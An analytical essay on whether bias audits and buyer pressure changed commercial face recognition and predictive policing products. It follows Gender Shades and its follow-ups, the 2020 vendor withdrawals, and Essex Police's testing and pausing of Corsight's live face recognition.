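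The services misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the difference, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were consistent and the members' skin tones varied. Microsoft's service correctly classified every man and every lighter-skinned woman there, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

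The researchers also planned how to release the results. In December 2017 they sent the three companies the paper with company names removed, which gave each one time to respond before the New York Times covered the study in February 2018. The published version named all three, so each company then knew that its rivals had the same problem and might fix it first.

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test with the same portraits in August 2018. They added two companies the first study had not named, Amazon and the smaller American company Kairos.

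| Company | Named in 2018 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 31.4 points |

The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the named companies. The collection contains about 270 of these women, so Microsoft's mistakes on them fell from about 56 to four, while Amazon's service got about 85 wrong. All three named companies had released new versions by then, IBM after 66 days and the others after about six months. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so they did not have to make the software worse for everyone else.

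### How much of this the audit caused

The researchers did not choose at random which companies to name, so the difference between named and unnamed companies is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. For the first study, they picked large companies with public demonstrations of their software. For the second, they added Amazon because police were using its product, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. With only five companies, chance is also a serious explanation. There are ten ways to pick three companies out of five, so even if naming had no effect, the named three would have had the three lowest error rates one time in ten.

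Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos on these portraits in 2017, so they may have improved just as much as the others from a worse starting point. The gap between the two groups of companies is also small in one case, as IBM, the worst of the named companies, misclassified only about 15 fewer darker-skinned women than Kairos.

The companies could have prepared for the second test. Raji and Buolamwini say that nobody had shared the portraits with any company, but *Gender Shades* has a footnote inviting readers to download them, and the parliaments' websites they came from were public. IBM rebuilt the test and announced an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Amazon similarly defended Rekognition by pointing to a stricter threshold.

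Most of the evidence that *Gender Shades* mattered comes from what the companies did. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they released their new versions, and the improvements were largest for the people it had highlighted, partly because the services already made almost no mistakes about lighter-skinned men. The study very likely made these two companies act sooner than they would have otherwise. The evidence is weaker for Face++. Its maker, Megvii, said little about the study, at least in English, yet Face++ improved the most. Kairos spoke openly about bias and still had an error rate of 22.5%, so a company's public statements are a poor guide to its software.

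When Raji and Buolamwini revisited their results in 2023, they still thought that naming companies had worked, but they put more weight on its limits. They acknowledged that the companies might have tuned their products to this one collection of photos, and warned that progress in guessing gender might not carry over to matching faces, which is what police use the software for. In December 2019, almost two years after *Gender Shades* appeared, NIST reported large gaps in false matches, which supports this warning.

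In April 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had refused to sell face recognition to a Californian police agency that wanted to scan people whenever officers stopped them. Microsoft had concluded that the software would lead police to wrongly hold women and people from minorities more often than others. This is one of the clearest examples of a vendor turning down a sale because of a known weakness. By then Microsoft had almost closed the gap between groups in how accurately its software guessed gender, and the product was doing well on the most famous test of bias.

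### What companies left unrepaired

A later test suggests that companies fix the problems critics measure. In October 2019, Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested services from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). They compared how accurately each service performed several tasks for darker- and lighter-skinned men and women. No earlier audit had covered Clarifai.

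| Company | Earlier public audit of guessing gender | Gap in guessing gender | Gap in guessing age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 0.25 points | 29.5 points |
| Amazon | Yes | 0.5 points | 29.1 points |
| Clarifai | No | 19.1 points | 11.2 points |

Amazon's result adds to the case for publicity. It had the largest gap in August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini named it in January 2019, and by October its gap in guessing gender was tiny. But the later test used celebrity photographs, which may be easier for such services, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The only unnamed vendor that might serve as a comparison is Clarifai, which still had a gap about as large as the ones *Gender Shades* had found.

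The gaps in guessing age are harder to interpret because the celebrities' average age varied between groups, from 32 for lighter-skinned women to 41 for darker-skinned men, and some ages are harder to guess than others. Clarifai's smaller gap doesn't show that it worked well, because its age estimates were wrong for almost half of all the photographs. Still, differences of 29 points are too large to ignore in products whose makers had said they were working on bias. Raji and colleagues concluded that outside audits may only encourage companies to fix the tasks that auditors test in public.

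They also objected to treating a good audit result as permission to deploy a product, though they thought an audit could justify stopping one. Guessing gender can harm transgender people even when the software is accurate by its own standard, so a company that perfects this feature may have spent its effort on something it should have dropped. Microsoft in effect accepted the point about gender in June 2022, when it began to retire the features that guess gender and age.

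Publicity can also make a product harder to test. Raji and colleagues report that IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019 and that Kairos put its product behind an expensive paywall. Both changes kept some developers from using flawed software. But large customers could keep using such products, while researchers lost the access they had used to find the flaws.

Other studies suggest the repairs were incomplete. *Two-Face* (2021) lists several later audits that still found differences between groups, with results that varied over time. *Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested commercial services on photographs of cricketers. On players from richer countries, the disparity ranged from nearly 3% for Microsoft to nearly 10% for Face++, the service that had improved most in 2018. Microsoft's service identified gender correctly in 98% of the original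 pictures, but in only 51% after the researchers added masks. Improvements measured on official portraits may disappear when pictures change in ordinary ways, and police rarely have official portraits of the people they are looking for.

*Gender Shades* may also have been unusually effective. *AI auditing* (2024), a review of the field, found that product audits seldom demand concrete change and that their effects are rarely visible at the time of publication. Most audits are never repeated, so nobody knows whether the companies responded. For police software, the nearest equivalent to a repeat audit is NIST's series of public tests, which also name the developers. Those developers have made uneven progress since 2018, which suggests that naming helps those who already want to improve but that others can ignore it.

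### Two years of refusals at Amazon

Criticism took much longer to affect who could buy the software. Amazon first disputed the audit of Rekognition, saying that guessing gender was a different task from recognising a person and that the researchers had tested an old version. The first objection was sound, as Raji and Buolamwini's own later caution confirms. But it did not show that Rekognition matched darker-skinned women accurately, and Amazon's algorithms were not among the 189 that NIST tested that year.

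Pressure from Amazon's employees and shareholders was no more successful. In June 2018 employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, asking him to stop selling Rekognition to the police. More than 450 had signed by that October, but the sales continued. At the annual meeting in May 2019, shareholders voted on two non-binding proposals. The first, to stop selling face recognition to governments unless the board concluded that it did not threaten civil rights, won 2.4% of the vote. The second, for an independent study of those risks, won 27.5%.

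More than a quarter of the votes favoured finding out about the harm, but only 2.4% favoured giving up the revenue first. Investors who want information may later use it to demand a withdrawal, but a board can safely ignore a proposal with so little support. Shareholders voted on Rekognition again on 27 May 2020, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* notes, and the proposals failed again.

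Two days before that meeting, a Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd. Protests against police violence spread across the United States, and within three weeks IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had announced limits on face recognition. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* called Amazon's decision a reversal of its long defence of police use and linked it to activists' fears of unjust arrests at the protests.

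Access Now's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition* credits the decision to years of pressure from civil society groups and investors. Access Now is a campaign group and has an interest in that explanation, but it is at least partly right. The protests explain the timing, since Amazon had resisted the same demands two weeks earlier, but not why three technology companies all chose to give up face recognition. The audits and campaigns had probably made it the obvious candidate. We can't tell from the order of events whether the protests alone, or the audits and campaigns alone, would have been enough.

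### What the companies withdrew in 2020

IBM acted first, on 8 June. In a letter reproduced in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*, its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" face recognition or analysis software. Digital Trends' *IBM will no longer develop or research facial recognition tech* reported that IBM would also stop developing and researching the technology. According to Rappler, the letter also said that vendors and users share responsibility for testing AI for bias. Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020) presented the announcement as IBM leaving the business entirely.

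Amazon followed on 10 June with *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*. The short statement said that the pause might give Congress time to pass suitable rules, but it did not mention bias or accuracy. Amazon exempted organisations that use Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. The next day Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to American police departments until the country had a national law grounded in human rights.

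| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it withdrew | "General purpose" face recognition and analysis | Police use of Rekognition's face recognition | Sales of face recognition |
| From whom | All customers | Police | Police departments in the United States |
| For how long | No end date | One year, extended in May 2021 until further notice | Until Congress passes a suitable law |
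| What remained possible | Systems built for a particular purpose | Use by groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims | Sales to other customers, including police abroad |
| Later developments | Home Office contract in 2023 | FBI project listed in 2024 | Approval required from 2022, further limits on police in 2024 |

The companies gave up less than the headlines suggested. IBM had removed face recognition from its public service nine months earlier. Microsoft said in the same announcement that it was not selling the technology to American police departments. Amazon had police customers, but only one, the Oregon sheriff's office, was widely known. Other companies supplied most American police forces, so the withdrawals affected a small part of the market.

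The wording of IBM's 2020 letter also left room for later sales. In 2023 the Home Office awarded IBM a contract worth about £54.7 million for a system to match fingerprints and, in a later phase, faces, for police and immigration officers. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system was not general-purpose and did not serve mass surveillance. That fits the letter's wording, but most people who read that IBM was leaving the facial recognition business would not have expected it to build a face matching system for a government. A search that wrongly lists a woman's photograph also affects her in the same way whether or not IBM calls the product general-purpose.

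Amazon's terms also leave it unclear how its pause on police use of face matching applies to federal agencies. The terms describe the pause as covering police departments that compare faces in criminal investigations. An inventory of the US Justice Department's AI, reported in January 2024, included an early-stage FBI project that used Rekognition. The entry described searching images for items such as weapons, nudity and "other identifying information". Rekognition has many functions besides matching faces, so the entry does not prove that Amazon broke its promise.

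Since 2020, Microsoft has tightened its rules the most. In June 2022 it began requiring customers to apply for access to face recognition and state their purpose. In May 2024 it also barred American police departments from using OpenAI's models for face recognition through its Azure OpenAI service. Microsoft wanted elected governments to decide the matter, but Congress has still not passed the national law that the company made a condition of resuming sales to police, so its temporary refusal has become close to permanent.

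Amazon and Microsoft waited for legislation before returning to the market, and IBM set no conditions. None of the three announcements made a return depend on closing the gap in error rates. A pause tied to technical standards, as the ACM committee wanted, would have given the companies a reason to close their gaps. Instead, they had a reason to lobby for a law or to lose interest in police customers altogether.

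### Whether other vendors took the business

Defenders of continued sales predict that another vendor will replace one that withdraws. Plenty of other vendors were available. Burt (2026), in *Second US federal biometrics contract win of 2026 for ROC*, reports that the US Justice Department is buying face recognition and other video analysis from ROC for federal criminal investigations, under a contract that could exceed $64 million. ROC, formerly Rank One Computing, was one of the developers of the Michigan system in Robert Williams's case. The publicity his arrest received in June 2020, the same month as the withdrawals, did not keep the company out of the federal market.

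Clearview AI also kept its government customers, although critics have attacked it for collecting billions of photographs from the internet without permission. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the software months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases. NEC and Idemia have kept selling to public bodies too.

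These sales show that governments could still buy face recognition after 2020, but they are weaker evidence that other vendors replaced the companies that withdrew. NEC, Idemia and Rank One were already selling to governments before 2020 and might have won the same contracts if Amazon had stayed. The Justice Department's contract also covers video tools other than face recognition, so its full value overstates the demand for face searches.

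The Clearview purchase counts slightly against the idea that vendors are interchangeable. The bureau's notice was "sole-source", meaning it intended to buy from one supplier without a competition. Clearview's main attraction is its own collection of photographs, and neither Amazon nor Microsoft sold anything like it. If Clearview stopped selling, an agency that wanted to search the whole internet for a face might not find an equal replacement, though a police force that only wants to search its own custody photographs has many more choices.

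A better test would be to list the police forces that used Rekognition in May 2020 and check what each was using a year later. If most had bought a rival's product, the prediction would be right for this case. If most had gone back to working without face recognition, Amazon's pause would have reduced police use of the technology. Amazon has never published a list of its police customers, which makes this difficult to study.

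There is little sign that the replacements were worse. NEC, Idemia and Rank One had all submitted algorithms to NIST's public tests, while Amazon had stayed out of NIST's 2019 study. A police force that switched from Amazon's Rekognition to one of these three could at least have looked up its error rates by demographic group. Clearview fits the prediction of worse replacements better on privacy than on accuracy, since its rivals did not build their products by gathering strangers' photographs on the scale that Clearview did.

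Predictive policing is a clearer example of a product surviving criticism. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) note in *The Fall of an Algorithm* that PredPol kept dozens of customers after cities such as Palo Alto had dropped it, and that it renamed itself Geolitica a month after the Los Angeles police stopped using its software. The company has since disappeared, but SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, acquired some of its intellectual property in 2023 and still maintained versions of the forecasting software at the time of the study.

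### Whether anyone was scanned less

Criticism would most help the people whose faces police search if it led to fewer searches or fewer false matches. There is no good evidence that the vendors' withdrawals did either. The withdrawals covered too little of the market, and there is no national count of American police searches that would show a decline. British police do publish figures, and their searches of stored images have risen. Repairs to software that guesses gender did not help anyone in a police database.

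Criticism has reduced use more visibly when it reached governments. Raji and colleagues list San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, among the cities that had banned or restricted face recognition by early 2020. A ban on use covers every vendor's software, so a rival cannot undo it by offering a replacement. A ban can still be temporary, as Virginia's was.

Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues found the same pattern in their study of abandoned algorithms, which examined 40 campaigns against systems used in policing, welfare, hiring, education and other fields. They built a timeline for each campaign from news reports, court papers and public records. In 24 cases, some organisation stopped developing or using the system. Most did so by choice, often after an audit or press coverage. Oregon's human services department, for example, decided to drop its tool for screening child abuse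 reports a few weeks after a news investigation into a similar system prompted questions about racial bias.

The figure of 24 out of 40 can't be treated as a success rate, because the researchers chose cases with plenty of public documentation, and well-documented campaigns probably succeed more often than obscure ones. They also classed a product as abandoned if a single customer dropped it, so they counted PredPol as a success even though it still had other customers. The study is more useful for explaining which campaigns moved quickly.

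Consumer products were withdrawn fastest. When an eating disorder charity's chatbot gave harmful advice, users could post the conversation online, and the charity soon took the chatbot down. People are much slower to discover software that officials use on them. Pittsburgh had tried out a predictive policing system for more than a year before a public report revealed it, and students then had to file a records request to learn that nobody had meaningfully consulted the affected neighbourhoods.

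Face search has the same problem, but worse. In 2017, a darker-skinned woman could upload her portrait to IBM's public service and see whether it misclassified her as a man. She can't check how often police software confuses her with somebody else, because she has no access to the database or the results. Outside critics can test the algorithm if the vendor sells it openly, or rely on NIST's tests if it doesn't, but only the buyer can test the whole system as the police use it.

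## Whether testing and pressure by buyers change what vendors do

Essex Police tested a whole system on its own streets, but started only after the cameras were in use. The force runs live face recognition from marked vans, with a watchlist of about 2,000 people, including suspects and missing people. Digital Barriers sells the system, which uses a matching algorithm from the Israeli developer Corsight. When a study suggested that the algorithm was biased, the force stopped using it for more than seven months and Corsight altered it. Few other buyers have pressed a supplier over bias and published so much about what happened next.

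### The test results Corsight supplied

Essex Police chose the system in the first half of 2024. It asked for independent evidence about bias because of the public sector equality duty, and Corsight sent two sets of American results from 2022. The force also ran a two-day trial with its own officers in July 2024. The trial produced no false matches at a threshold of 45 out of 100, and the force set the threshold at 55 to be safer. But the force had neither carried out nor commissioned any "formal or detailed" testing by mid-January 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*, although the vans had been in use since August.

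Corsight's main evidence was a "bias differential" of 0.0006, which it said was the lowest of any algorithm NIST had tested. Stephen Jennings, the detective superintendent who authorises the deployments, explains the calculation in *Equality impact assessment* (2026). At a threshold that gave white men a false match rate of 0.001 (one per 1,000 comparisons), the rate was 0.0011 for Black women, 0.0007 for Black men and 0.0005 for white women. Subtracting the lowest rate from the highest gives 0.0006.

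When two groups' false match rates are both low, the difference between them is small even if one rate is many times the other. If, at a stricter threshold, one group had one false match per million comparisons and another had 100, the differential would be about 0.0001. That is about a sixth of Corsight's, but the second group would have 100 times as many false matches per comparison.

Comparing only four broad groups also misses differences within them. When NIST compared groups by age, sex and region of birth, the same algorithm's highest false match rate was 113 times its lowest. Computer Weekly found that at least 21 algorithms had a lower ratio, the lowest being 5, for an algorithm from Idemia. The 0.0006 and the 113 can both be correct, since they come from different groups and thresholds, but the algorithm was not the least biased on NIST's own ranking.

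NIST also confirmed to Computer Weekly that the figure came from one-to-one comparison, while a police camera compares each passer-by with the whole watchlist. If each comparison with a Black woman had a 0.0011 chance of a false match, and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match against 2,000 people would be

1 − (1 − 0.0011)^2000 ≈ 0.89.

At the setting behind the 0.0006 figure, the cameras would wrongly flag about nine in ten of the Black women who walked past and more than six in ten of the white women. But Essex Police had recorded only four false positives among 2.6 million faces by February 2026. The live system must therefore work at a far stricter setting, and the force could not learn from the 0.0006 figure how large the gap between groups would be at that setting.

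Corsight called the facts in Computer Weekly's article "partial, manipulated and misleading" and said that NIST and others had proved its algorithms were the least biased in the industry. It did not identify an error in the article or answer questions about whether it had tested for one-to-many use and why it had submitted nothing to NIST since 2022.

In the other American test, by the Department of Homeland Security, Corsight's algorithm recognised more than 99.3% of people in every skin tone group. That is a good result for missed matches, but the test did not cover false ones. In August 2023, the department publicly distanced itself from Corsight's claim to be "#1" in the test, saying it did not know what the claim referred to. Essex Police began its purchase months later, so a little research would have given the force a reason to treat the company's summaries with care.

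The force also made an error in an earlier version of its equality assessment. It promised a threshold of at least 0.6 because false matches were evenly spread at that level, but that finding came from a test of NEC's algorithm, which Essex does not use and whose scores are not comparable with Corsight's. Karen Yeung, a law professor at the University of Birmingham, called the assessment "clearly inadequate". The force replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing. Such a clause gives a buyer some leverage, but it lets the supplier, which wants the sale, choose the test.

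### The Cambridge study

In February 2025, University of Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past Essex Police's working facial recognition cameras in Chelmsford. At the threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants more often than others by a statistically significant margin. According to Jennings, it recognised about ten more people in every 100 among Black participants than among white participants.

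This gap is in missed matches, so it does not cause innocent passers-by to be stopped, and its effects differ from those of the gap in the Police National Database. If two men are wanted for the same offence and only one is white, the white man is more likely to walk past unnoticed and avoid arrest. Among missing children on the watchlist, the gap disadvantages white children, who are less likely to be found.

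False matches were rare, but Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that four of the six people wrongly matched were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the participants. The researchers thought chance alone was an unlikely explanation. If each wrong match had a one-in-four chance of involving a Black participant, the probability of four or more in six would be

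15 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25⁵ × 0.75 + 0.25⁶ ≈ 3.8%.

Chance alone would produce a result like this about once in 26 studies. That is suggestive, but it depends on one person. If three of the six people had been Black instead of four, the probability would have been 17%, too high to call the result unlikely. The earlier tests of other algorithms make a real gap more plausible than these six people alone would.

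Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), which explains the results to the public, leaves this out. It states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' comment. The force could fairly have said that the evidence was weak.

### Why the National Physical Laboratory found no significant gap

The National Physical Laboratory tested the same product for the police's National Biometric Function. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used footage from 2022, in which 401 volunteers made almost 4,000 walks past police cameras in London and Cardiff.

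| | Cambridge | National Physical Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Live cameras in Chelmsford, 2025 | Recorded footage from London and Cardiff, 2022 |
| Participants | 188 actors | 401 volunteers |
| Watchlist members found at threshold 55 | 50.7% | 89.3% |
| Black participants compared with white | About 10 points higher | 3 points higher |
| Did the test find a significant ethnic gap in correct matches? | Yes | No |
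| People wrongly matched | Six, of whom four were Black | Three at threshold 55: a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man |

The two tests disagree less than their headlines suggest. In both, the algorithm found Black people more often than white people. The Laboratory's rates ranged from 94.3% for Black men to 86.5% for white men, a difference of about three times its standard error. Comparing only the two most different groups of six exaggerates the evidence, and the Laboratory's overall test across the groups was not significant, since chance could produce such a result 15% of the time. The test therefore left open whether the algorithm finds some groups more often than others.

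The test conditions probably explain much of the rest. The volunteers walked past on bright days, and the Laboratory searched for them with good portraits taken the same day. When a system finds nine people in ten, groups have less room to differ than when it finds half. The recognition rate also varied from 84% to 93% between days and places, and more Black volunteers attended on the best day, which would have raised their average for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

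The Laboratory had too few false matches at threshold 55 to find a gap. There were only seven, and its rates imply that one Black woman accounted for five of them. It used a watchlist of 180,000 to make errors easier to observe. At looser thresholds, where there were more errors, the pattern was clear:

| Threshold | False matches | People wrongly matched | Rate, Black women | Rate, white women | Rate, white men |
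|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 27 | 5.0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 21 | 10 | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 55 | 7 | 3 | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |
| 60 | 2 | 1 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |

The difference was statistically significant at 50 and below. An algorithm that confuses Black women more often at 50 is unlikely to treat everyone alike at 55. The gap probably persists, but errors become so rare that a test of 401 people cannot measure it.

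How much this matters depends on the size of the watchlist. With 1,800 people on it instead of 180,000, the Laboratory expects about a hundredth as many false matches, or roughly one for every 12,000 Black women who pass at threshold 55. National police guidance suggests keeping the rate below one in 1,000. The Laboratory calls a system "equitable" if any significant difference between groups is inconsequential in practice, and it used that limit to decide. By that standard, Corsight's algorithm would be equitable with a small watchlist even at threshold 45, where Black women had more than 20 times as many false matches as white men. A supplier that advertised such a result as proof of equal treatment would be misusing it.

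On 23 March, days after the press had reported the less favourable Cambridge results, Corsight AI (2026) announced that the Laboratory had confirmed "consistent results across diverse real-world use cases". When a buyer commissions two tests, a vendor can promote the one with the better results.

### The pause and Corsight's changes

The force last used the cameras on 26 August 2025 and has given two accounts of why it then paused. It told Computer Weekly that the Cambridge study had indicated potential bias. Jennings also gives that reason, but he says the pause followed three false matches in the preceding nine days.

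In the first of these, on 18 August, an officer had loaded an image of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the software should have refused. On 23 August a picture of reasonable quality scored 55.19, just above the threshold. On 26 August the software matched a passer-by to a large side-view photograph of a missing child, with a score of 75.46. The operating procedure of Essex Police (2026) blames image quality for all three. That is convincing for the first but less so for the third, because the image was more than twice the recommended file size and the Laboratory saw no false match above 61 in its test. A side view may be a poor picture even when the file is large, but no threshold the force was considering would have prevented the third false match.

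The first case is also evidence of how well a vendor's fixes work. After a thumbnail picture caused a false match in October 2024, Corsight reconfigured the software to reject such images. Jennings wrote that this would prevent a repeat, but ten months later the software accepted another thumbnail.

This time the settings became stricter. The software now ignores faces on camera that are less than 60 pixels wide, up from 50, and rejects watchlist pictures with faces less than 100 pixels wide. Corsight also analysed the algorithm and told the force it had reduced the difference in correct matches and was working on further improvements. ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), from the county's data analytics centre, record that the supplier had made adjustments by November. The committee, which advises the police, told the force not to ignore either study and suggested asking both research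 teams together why their results differed.

The force kept the threshold at 55. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, advised against going above it because the cameras would miss more offenders. In the Laboratory's test, raising it to 60 reduced false matches from seven to two, but also reduced the share of watchlist members found from 89.3% to 86.7%. The value of that change is debatable when false matches are already so rare.

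The regulator, the ICO, had little to do with the start of the pause. It says the force had stopped before its auditors arrived in November, although Biometric Update later attributed the pause to the audit. The ICO made the pause public in March 2026, almost seven months after it began. According to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the auditors wanted the force to reduce the risks before it resumed. They also rated its data protection for live face recognition as "reasonable", so the audit was hardly an obstacle to resuming.

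### Whether the repair worked

Deployments resumed in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives Corsight's figures for the first 22 deployments: 353,000 faces scanned, 173 alerts, 143 interventions and no false positives. The vans were still in use in late October, when Crow's Nest's *Suffolk Constabulary will deploy live…* (2026) listed deployments in Basildon and Southend.

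Finding no false positives among 353,000 faces is weak evidence of improvement. At the old rate of four in 2.6 million, the force would have expected about 0.5 false positives and had a 58% chance of seeing none. The count may also be incomplete. Under the force's own definitions, an alert is false if an operator dismisses it as a mismatch, even if nobody approaches the person. Corsight's figures leave 30 alerts that led to no intervention, and some of these may have been false.

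The older figures are similarly puzzling. At the Laboratory's rate for a small watchlist, one in 57,000, the force should have had about 45 false alerts among its 2.6 million faces, not four. The volunteers were more ethnically diverse than most Essex crowds, which would account for part of the difference. The cameras may also have counted some people more than once, and operators may have discarded wrong matches before an officer approached anyone. If operators did so, the human check was working, but the number of people wrongly stopped is a poor measure of how often the algorithm was wrong.

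The deployment record is even less useful for the problem Cambridge found, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past unnoticed. Essex Police says its past alerts, interventions and arrests show no disparity, and it now reviews them every quarter. But it does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it cannot calculate what share of each ethnic group the cameras identified. South Wales Police had the same difficulty with its alerts in the *Bridges* case.

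Only another controlled test could show whether Corsight's update closed the gap, and there is no sign that anyone independent has run one. The force's May 2026 explanation relies on the two original studies, the supplier's assurance and expert advice on interpreting the results. The Cambridge study came before the update, and the Laboratory's results probably describe the old version too, because its test began in May 2025. The force is therefore trusting the supplier on whether the update worked, as it had earlier trusted a supplier's summary of its own test results.

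No other British force is known to have suspended Corsight's software because of the Cambridge findings. Kent Police has since adopted a joint policy on live face recognition that was developed from Essex's, but this does not prove that Kent uses the same algorithm. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the ICO's audits of five forces found inconsistent compliance and a need for significant improvement.

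### London and South Wales

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police tested NEC's algorithm more thoroughly before expanding its use, but only after the Court of Appeal had ruled in *Bridges* that a force must find out about possible bias. The Alan Turing Institute's *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing* (2023) records that the Metropolitan Police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to examine the algorithm's use with live cameras, in searches of stored images, and in a phone app that lets an officer photograph someone and search for a match. Volunteers walked past the live cameras in summer 2022, two years after the ruling.

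Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* reports that the Laboratory found no variation between groups in the searches or the phone app. For the live cameras, the Laboratory found settings at which the differences were not statistically significant. The forces could therefore keep NEC's product and choose a suitable threshold. No change to the algorithm is known to have followed, and the buyers had no obvious reason to demand one.

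The test remained useful because the Laboratory kept the footage and could run Corsight's algorithm on the same task three years later. It also shows that a buyer's test may change how the buyer uses a product without changing what the vendor sells. That can be enough to protect people as long as the buyer keeps to the safer setting, but not if the buyer then loosens the threshold to get more leads, as British police chiefs did with the Police National Database.

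### Buyers that walked away

American buyers have ended contracts with criticised vendors, but usually for reasons other than bias. Orlando was one of the first cities to try Amazon's Rekognition on live cameras. Civil rights groups attacked the pilot, and the city dropped it in July 2019. Officials said they lacked the staff and equipment to make progress and had struggled with camera quality and bandwidth. Amazon could conclude from this explanation that it needed to make the product easier to install, but not that it needed to make it fairer.

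The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020. Campaigners had argued for years that its forecasts sent officers to Black and Latino neighbourhoods, but the police chief, Michel Moore, cited the pandemic's effect on his budget. A year earlier, the department's inspector general had been unable to establish whether the software reduced crime. The criticism may have made the contract easier to cut, since a chief short of money will probably cut unpopular and unproven products first. Still, the department ended the contract without telling PredPol that fairer forecasts would have saved it.

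In June 2020, the city council of Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol began, banned predictive policing over concerns about racial bias, with an exception if the council found that a system would not perpetuate bias. Vendors could in principle meet that condition. But the police had already stopped using PredPol's software by then, so the company had no current revenue there to protect.

| Buyer and supplier | What the buyer did | Reason given | Known change to the product as a result |
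|---|---|---|---|
| Essex Police, Corsight | Paused from August 2025 to April 2026 | Possible bias; three false matches | Algorithm adjusted and image limits tightened |
| Metropolitan and South Wales forces, NEC | Tested in 2022 and continued | Equality duty | None; the forces chose a suitable setting |
| Home Office, Cognitec | Bought a rival's algorithm | Expansion, accuracy and, later, bias | None |
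| New South Wales Police, Cognitec | Stopped in 2025 | None given | None |
| Orlando, Amazon | Ended its pilot in 2019 | Lack of resources, technical trouble | None |
| Los Angeles police, PredPol | Ended use in 2020 | Budget | None |
| Santa Cruz, PredPol | Banned predictive policing in 2020 | Bias and civil rights | None |

A buyer's public reason may not be its real one. A police force that admits to dropping software over bias risks lawsuits from people it has already arrested, so "budget" is a safer explanation. But the stated reason matters a good deal for the effect on vendors, because a company can only respond to a complaint it has heard. A buyer might also complain in private, and that would not appear in a table like this one.

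### What was present when a supplier changed

Corsight altered its algorithm after an independent test had found a specific difference between groups, and while its customer had paused its use of the product. The adjustments had begun by November 2025, but the public did not learn of the pause or the Cambridge results until March 2026. Therefore, neither headlines about the pause nor the ICO's published audit can have caused the change, although Corsight may have expected both.

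In May 2025 Computer Weekly used documents obtained by Big Brother Watch to expose the weakness of the force's equality assessment. The article did not prompt the Cambridge fieldwork, which was already over, but by then the force was under scrutiny from people who would have noticed if it had received a bad result and carried on. Big Brother Watch said in 2026 that events had proved its warnings right. It was right about the lack of testing, but the gap that led to the pause was in correct matches, not mainly in the false matches campaigners had feared.

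Independent testing seems to matter most. Microsoft and IBM improved their software after *Gender Shades* without any buyer threatening to leave, and Cognitec reduced its false matches over years of public testing by NIST. In each case the developer had a measured fault to work on. The buyers in Los Angeles and Orlando had no such measurement, and no repair is known to have followed when they left. These few cases suggest a pattern but don't establish a rule, and the companies that respond to tests may be those that were already willing to improve.

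The threat to stop using a system probably adds urgency, especially if the supplier hopes for more sales. Essex was a showcase for Corsight when the government planned to increase the number of live face recognition vans from 10 to 50. In its policy on live face recognition, Essex Police (2026) says it will try out alternative suppliers where appropriate, which keeps some of that pressure in place. A small American city that depends on one supplier for its records could not make the same threat so easily.

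Regulators and courts have had the most effect on buyers. *Bridges* led two forces to commission a test, and the ICO made the Essex pause public, but neither dealt directly with a developer. The ICO could have made the Essex case much more informative by asking for a repeat test before the vans returned to use. The Laboratory already holds the footage, the portraits and its results for the earlier version, so testing the updated algorithm would need no new volunteers. A buyer could write the same requirement into its contract and withhold payment for a repair until the repaired algorithm passes.
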